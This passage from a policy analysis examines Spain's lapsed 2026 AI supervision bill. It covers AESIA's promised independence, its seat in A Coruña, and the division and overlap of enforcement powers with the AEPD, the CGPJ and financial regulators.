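The government answered its critics in the second additional provision of the Congreso de los Diputados text. Within six months of the law taking effect, the government would have had to start a reform giving AESIA "full organic and functional independence". Besides the guarantees in the table, the new rules would have covered conflicts of interest and ensured enough money, staff and technical means. AESIA's existing cases, contracts and property would have carried over.

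The guarantees listed meet most of the critics' demands, but the government would only have had to propose the reform, with no deadline for adopting it and no penalty for failing to. In the explanatory memorandum, the government described the provision as a six-month limit for adapting the agency, which suggests that the reform would be finished by then, but only the article itself is binding.

The bill also left AESIA's legal form open. It referred to Article 84 of Spain's public-sector law, which lists the types of state body. These include both independent administrative authorities, such as the AEPD, and state agencies, which is AESIA's current form. The promised guarantees point towards an independent authority. Creating one takes a law, so the government would have needed parliament's support a second time.

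Only AESIA's powers over elections had to wait for the reform. They covered systems meant to sway voters and certain biometric systems used in democratic processes, but not software that merely helps a party organise its campaign. AESIA's other powers, including fines, would have started under the old statute the day after the law was published. If the reform had stalled, AESIA could have fined companies for years under a director whom the ministry could remove at will, but it would never have gained its powers over elections.

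The government had a practical reason for this sequence. The bans already applied and Spain had no law on penalties, so waiting for a new agency would have left the bans without effective enforcement for longer. That is a fair argument for letting AESIA start work, but it does not explain why the bill could not have given the director a fixed term and protection from dismissal straight away.

By contrast, an Irish bill presented on 24 June 2026 would set up the country's AI Office as an independent statutory body from the start, according to an August dossier by the research department of the Congreso de los Diputados. The bill was still going through parliament at that point, so Ireland's approach, like Spain's, was still a plan.

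ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried Spain's top data protection authority, which has its own independence to defend. Now that the bill has lapsed, no one has a duty to propose the reform. A new government could promise it again, but it would do better to write the guarantees into the law that gives AESIA its powers.

### The choice of A Coruña

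The government put AESIA outside Madrid as part of an effort to move public institutions out of the capital, not to make the agency independent. In March 2022 it set up a procedure for deciding where new state bodies should go. The call for candidates to host AESIA appeared on 5 October that year, and sixteen cities applied. A Coruña's councillors debated their bid at an urgent session on 21 October (Concello da Coruña, 2022). The cabinet picked the city on 5 December, almost nine months before it approved the agency's statute. AlgorithmWatch called the contest "controversial".

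A Coruña helped its bid by offering La Terraza, a landmark in the Méndez Núñez gardens, since candidates earned credit for suitable premises. The government had expected the handover in August 2023, but the city and AESIA signed the agreement only in June 2024, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024). AESIA was responsible for adapting the rooms. The first employees worked from home until February 2025, when they moved to temporary offices on one floor of the Casa de Veeduría while builders renovated La Terraza. By September 2026, La Terraza was the agency's seat, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

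AESIA has hired slowly. In December 2025 it expected to have 55 employees within the next quarter, but it still had fewer than that the following October. Its seat in A Coruña may be a disadvantage, since a specialist agency might recruit more easily in Madrid. However, low planned salaries and slow selection procedures could explain the delay just as well. No one can blame the location without knowing how many candidates turned down a job because of it, or how a similar agency in Madrid had fared.

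Distance from other regulators is a smaller problem. The AEPD and the CGPJ are both in Madrid, and AESIA would have had to work with them often under the 2026 bill. Most of that work is forwarding complaints, sharing files and agreeing on interpretations, which officials can do remotely. Joint inspections would take more travel, but the companies could be anywhere in Spain.

A Coruña does have a university with AI researchers and a sizeable technology industry. In the Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026), Gago said that AESIA owed the university "a deep debt of gratitude" because its support had been essential in bringing the agency to the city. The two are planning joint work on AI literacy and specialist training. The training could eventually help AESIA recruit staff, if graduates stay in the city and the agency pays them enough. The ministry also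 sees the seat as a step in decentralising the state, a benefit that does not depend on how well AESIA supervises AI.

AESIA's location in A Coruña does not reduce the ministry's control, since the president and the ministry representatives keep their votes wherever the council meets. The seat is better protected than the director, because any move would have to follow the 2022 procedure for choosing locations, while the council can replace the director in a single vote.

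The seat has also given AESIA a financial tie to the city. In August 2026 the Concello da Coruña's *Convenio entre el Ayuntamiento de A Coruña y la Agencia Española* (2026) set out a draft agreement for a direct city grant to the agency, under commitments the city had made to the ministry in return for the seat. City councils use AI, so AESIA may have to investigate the council that subsidises it. This conflict is much smaller than the one with the ministry, and AESIA could reduce it by publishing what the city gives it and keeping staff who deal with the council off any such case.

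## How supervision is divided between AESIA, the data protection agency and other regulators

Under Article 5 of the 2026 bill, AESIA would have shared enforcement of the AI Act with data protection authorities, the judges' governing council, financial regulators and product-safety authorities. The AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, accepted a shared system but objected to any arrangement that made it depend on AESIA, which belongs to a ministry.

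### Who would have supervised what

| Authority | Banned practices | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools | Infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services, most emotion recognition, radio equipment |
| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build databases; sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Migration, asylum and borders; biometric identification and sorting outside policing, courts and elections |
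| CGPJ (governing council of the judiciary) | Predicting crime from a person's profile alone; live facial recognition by police | Policing and courts, including biometrics used there |
| Bank of Spain | None | Credit scoring by the financial firms it supervises |
| CNMV (securities regulator) | None | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Insurance directorate | None | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
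| Existing product authorities | None | AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, but not radio equipment |

In the explanatory memorandum in the Congreso de los Diputados text, the government said it chose a decentralised system because AI systems vary widely and each supervisor needs the right expertise. For example, a banking inspector already knows how lenders assess borrowers, and a medical device inspector knows how a faulty device can hurt a patient. The AI Act's rules on regulated products, finance and independence also limited the government's choice.

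*Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, a government slide deck from La Moncloa, made the same case for relying on Spain's existing sector authorities instead of building a new network, with AESIA as *árbitro*, or arbiter. That word overstates AESIA's role, because the agency would have chaired meetings, passed on complaints and dealt with Brussels but could not have settled a dispute between two other regulators.

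AESIA would also have been the default authority for anything the bill did not assign. For example, the Bank of Spain and the CNMV would have covered credit scoring only by firms they supervise, so AESIA would probably have handled the case of a phone company that scored customers before selling them handsets on instalments.

The bill left a larger gap over two new bans. When the cabinet approved it on 26 May 2026, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) announced that the EU had agreed on 7 May, at Spain's initiative, to add two prohibited systems to the existing eight. La Moncloa's slides list them as sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. AESIA would have supervised both bans by default, but Article 14 of the bill created penalties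 only for the original eight, so unless parliament amended it, AESIA would have had no matching fine for either new ban.

### One camera system, three supervisors

The AI Act prohibits inferring emotions at work unless the purpose is medical or safety-related, and AESIA would have enforced that ban. The ban covers camera software that labels warehouse workers as stressed or unmotivated based on their faces. La Moncloa's slides use almost the same case as their example of a banned system.

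The seller then adds a feature that guesses each person's religion or sexual orientation from their face. This is biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, so the AEPD would have been responsible. If a police force used the same cameras to look for faces in a passing crowd, the case would have gone to the CGPJ.

Which regulator supervises an AI system depends as much on who uses it as on what it does. A shop that uses software to read its customers' emotions is running a high-risk system, not a banned one, and AESIA would have supervised it. The AEPD would have supervised border guards using the same software, and the CGPJ would have supervised police officers using it.

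The bill made the AEPD responsible for enforcing the ban on sorting people by sensitive traits, with no exception for the police, but made the CGPJ responsible for high-risk biometric systems used in policing. If a police force sorted images by apparent ethnicity, the regulators would have had to decide whether the practice was banned or high-risk before they knew which of them was in charge.

Three authorities could have investigated the warehouse over the same camera. AESIA would have handled the AI Act case. The AEPD could have investigated under data protection law, because pictures of identifiable workers are personal data, and the Labour Inspectorate would have kept its own powers.

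A data protection complaint might have served the workers better. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority must tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can go to court if it does not deal with the complaint. The AI bill would have let the workers report the camera, but reporting it would not have made them a party to any penalty case.

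### What the AEPD can do without the bill

According to CADE's *Spanish Data Protection Agency clarifies its role in enforcing EU's AI act*, the AEPD said on 15 July 2025 that it could already act against banned AI systems that process personal data in breach of data protection rights, although Spain had not yet named it as an authority under the AI Act. The statement came shortly before the Act's penalty rules began to apply. The agency also advised organisations to prepare for the new duties and said it was assessing the extra staff and money it would need. In its September bulletin, the AEPD (2025) repeated that it could supervise and act on such systems.

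This matters more now that the bill has lapsed, because AESIA probably cannot yet fine anyone under the AI Act. The AEPD can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches of the GDPR. It imposed €48.1 million in penalties in 2025, according to apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims forces the AEPD to supervise* (2026).

Most of the banned practices involve personal data, so in December 2026 a company that uses them faces more risk from the AEPD than from AESIA. The AEPD cannot entirely replace AESIA, because data protection law governs only what organisations do with personal data. A developer that sells emotion-recognition software without handling any of its customers' data may be outside the AEPD's reach. The AEPD would also have to prove a breach of data protection law, since a breach of the AI Act alone is not enough.

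### Why the AEPD objected to the draft

The government's plans for dividing supervision went through at least three versions. The first, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza* of March 2025, gave the AEPD supervision of AI in policing and at borders, and of three banned practices, including live facial recognition. It gave supervision of AI in elections to the Central Electoral Board. The AEPD (2026) examined an intermediate draft in its legal report 0005/2026. The June 2026 bill transferred the Electoral Board's role to AESIA.

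Its main argument was that the AEPD would lose its independence if it had to rely on AESIA to do its work or follow AESIA's coordination measures. The AEPD is an independent administrative authority, and its statute forbids its staff to seek or accept instructions from any public or private body. The government had chosen it for sensitive fields because of that independence.

The argument is strongest on emergencies. After a serious incident, the draft let AESIA "promote, coordinate or adopt" whatever measures were necessary, even in another authority's field. If a border-control system wrongly flagged thousands of travellers, AESIA and the AEPD could have issued conflicting orders. The AEPD also had good reason to object to a clause that allowed AESIA, under an agreement, to process another authority's cases and possibly use that authority's public powers.

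Other objections were weaker. The draft required each authority to report to AESIA on its money and staff every year, or whenever AESIA asked. The AEPD saw this as a threat to its independence, but reporting on its resources would not let AESIA tell it how to decide cases. The AEPD's better argument was that the AI Act requires such reports only every two years, and the government had not explained why it wanted them more often.

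The AEPD accepted some central roles for AESIA. It asked the government to specify AESIA's functions as single point of contact and recommended a one-stop shop for complaints. The June bill included both.

### What changed in the June bill

The government accepted many of the AEPD's points, but not the ones that would have cost money or time.

| The AEPD's objection or request | The June 2026 bill | Result |
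|---|---|---|
| It should not supervise crime prediction, live facial recognition or other police AI | These went to the CGPJ | Accepted |
| AESIA could adopt emergency measures in its field | AESIA could propose, promote or coordinate them | Mostly accepted |
| AESIA could impose coordination measures on it | AESIA would encourage collaboration | Mostly accepted |
| It had to report on resources to AESIA every year | Report to the Commission every two years, through AESIA | Mostly accepted |
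| A ministry department could supervise and fine it when it assessed AI systems itself | Exempt from that control | Accepted |
| AESIA had to give an opinion before it could open a sandbox | No such requirement | Accepted |
| Anonymous reports had to go through AESIA | No AESIA channel; the general whistleblower law applied | Resolved |
| Assistance agreements with AESIA should expressly exclude it | Agreements allowed, with a general safeguard | Partly accepted |
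| Penalties for police misuse of live facial recognition lacked rules on authorisation | Penalties kept, still without those rules | Not accepted |
| Authorities needed at least six months to prepare | Most of the law effective the day after publication | Not accepted |
| New duties needed new money | No funding provision for the AEPD | Not accepted |

This table omits the joint committee of market surveillance authorities because the AEPD had already obtained the change it wanted. The March 2025 draft created the committee without limiting the force of its decisions. Before the AEPD wrote its 2026 report, the government added a clause under which independent administrative authorities would not be bound by those decisions, and the AEPD welcomed it. The June bill extended the exemption to the CGPJ.

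The AEPD had argued that the CGPJ and the public prosecutor's office were better placed to supervise police AI systems because they already supervise data that courts and prosecutors use for judicial purposes. The government's June bill transferred these systems to the CGPJ alone. This addressed the AEPD's objection but created an overlap, because much police work never comes before a judge and the AEPD remains responsible for data protection in ordinary police files. Under the first draft, the AEPD would have overseen both the software and the data in a crime-prediction system, but the June bill gave the software to the CGPJ.

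Under the AI Act, police may use live facial recognition only if national law sets detailed rules for authorising it. The first draft of Spain's bill included such rules, giving a judge 48 hours to decide each request. By the time the AEPD reviewed the text, the government had removed them but kept the penalties for police use without authorisation or beyond its limits. The AEPD called for either restoring the procedure or dropping the penalties. The June bill kept the penalties, which would have fallen on officers' employers, without providing any way to obtain authorisation.

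### The money the AEPD asked for

In its impact assessment of the draft, the government said the law would have no budgetary cost because other authorities could sign agreements with AESIA for "the most technical aspects" of supervision, and AESIA already had staff for that.

The AEPD replied that this would breach the AI Act's requirement that every authority have adequate resources. It added that technical help would leave much of the work uncovered, including handling complaints, giving guidance, recording incidents, withdrawing products, warning the public, writing mandatory reports and inspecting.

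The AEPD estimated that a new AI unit would cost €3 million, with 31 posts and 7 support posts. The draft under review had since given it more tasks, for which it wanted another seven senior posts at €450,000, bringing the total to 45 posts and €3.45 million. AESIA's own initial plan had only 41 posts for the entire agency, although AESIA had a longer list of systems to supervise.

The request looks high by comparison, though AESIA's plan was modest for the work it faced. The AEPD also made its estimates before the government moved police systems to the CGPJ, so it would probably have needed less than €3.45 million under the June bill. It would still have needed some funding, because biometric identification is technically difficult and the agency was already busy. The AEPD received a record 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before, according to apd.cat. In the foreword to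 its annual report, *Memoria 2025*, the agency said that new technologies, especially AI, and new EU regulations were considerably widening the work of data protection authorities.

The June bill did not resolve the funding objection. It included a commitment to give AESIA sufficient technical, financial and human resources as part of the agency's future reform, but no similar commitment for the AEPD. A later state budget could have provided the money.

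This weakens the safeguard on assistance agreements. Under these agreements, AESIA could have helped other authorities with technical work and the auxiliary parts of their cases. It could have supported their use of public powers only if its support did not affect their independence or specialist role. The AEPD could have refused to sign, but if it had no specialists of its own, it might have found it hard to turn down help from AESIA's. A separate budget would have protected the AEPD's independence better than the express exclusion it asked for.

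### How much overlap would have remained

The bill would have reduced conflicts between regulators without removing them. Under its most useful provision, a market surveillance authority would have had to request a report from another before making a decision that might affect the other's interests or powers. The report would have been due within 10 working days. In the warehouse case, AESIA would have had to consult the AEPD before ruling on the camera.

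The AEPD's answer would not have bound AESIA, because under Spanish administrative law such reports are advisory unless a law makes them binding. The consultation rule also applied only among market surveillance authorities, and the Labour Inspectorate was not one, so AESIA could have decided the case without consulting it. It is doubtful whether the AEPD would have had to consult AESIA when acting purely under data protection law.

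The joint committee would have dealt with broader disagreements, such as the boundary between emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. AESIA would have chaired it and provided its secretariat, the members would have written its rules, and the Secretariat of State for Security would have joined discussions involving public security. The committee's decisions would not have bound the AEPD or the CGPJ, so the members would have had to persuade each other. This would have protected their independence, but two regulators could have kept interpreting the same article differently until a court decided.

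Companies would have had some protection against double punishment. Article 33 barred a second penalty if the offender, the facts and the legal grounds were all the same. If one act broke several provisions of the AI law, the authority could impose only the penalty for the most serious breach. Neither rule would clearly have prevented separate fines under the AI Act and data protection law, because the two laws protect different interests.

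A warehouse operator with a turnover of €200 million could have faced fines of up to €35 million from AESIA for the banned practice and up to €20 million from the AEPD for misusing workers' data. Article 31 required AESIA to take the earlier fine into account, but not to subtract it. In *bpost* (2022), the EU Court of Justice allowed two authorities to punish the same conduct under different laws only if the rules made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated closely and the total was proportionate. The 10-day consultation would have helped with coordination, but the bill had no rule for calculating a proportionate total.

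In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the international law firm CMS warned that these authorities, along with 208 that protect fundamental rights, could each interpret the AI Act differently. It expected some unpredictability, at least in the first years. It also thought that letting so many authorities demand a high-risk system's source code was probably excessive, even though the Act allows this only when it is necessary and other evidence has proved insufficient.

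The figure of 2,000 overstates the problem for most companies, because it covers authorities for dozens of product categories. CMS's examples include a Greek recycling agency. A firm that sells recruitment software in Spain would have dealt mainly with AESIA and the AEPD. CMS accepted that a single regulator was impossible, because AI is part of every sector, and described Spain's earlier draft as an attempt to centralise part of the work. Firms that sell biometric software have the most reason to worry, because selling to a different customer or changing the software's function could have put them under a different supervisor.
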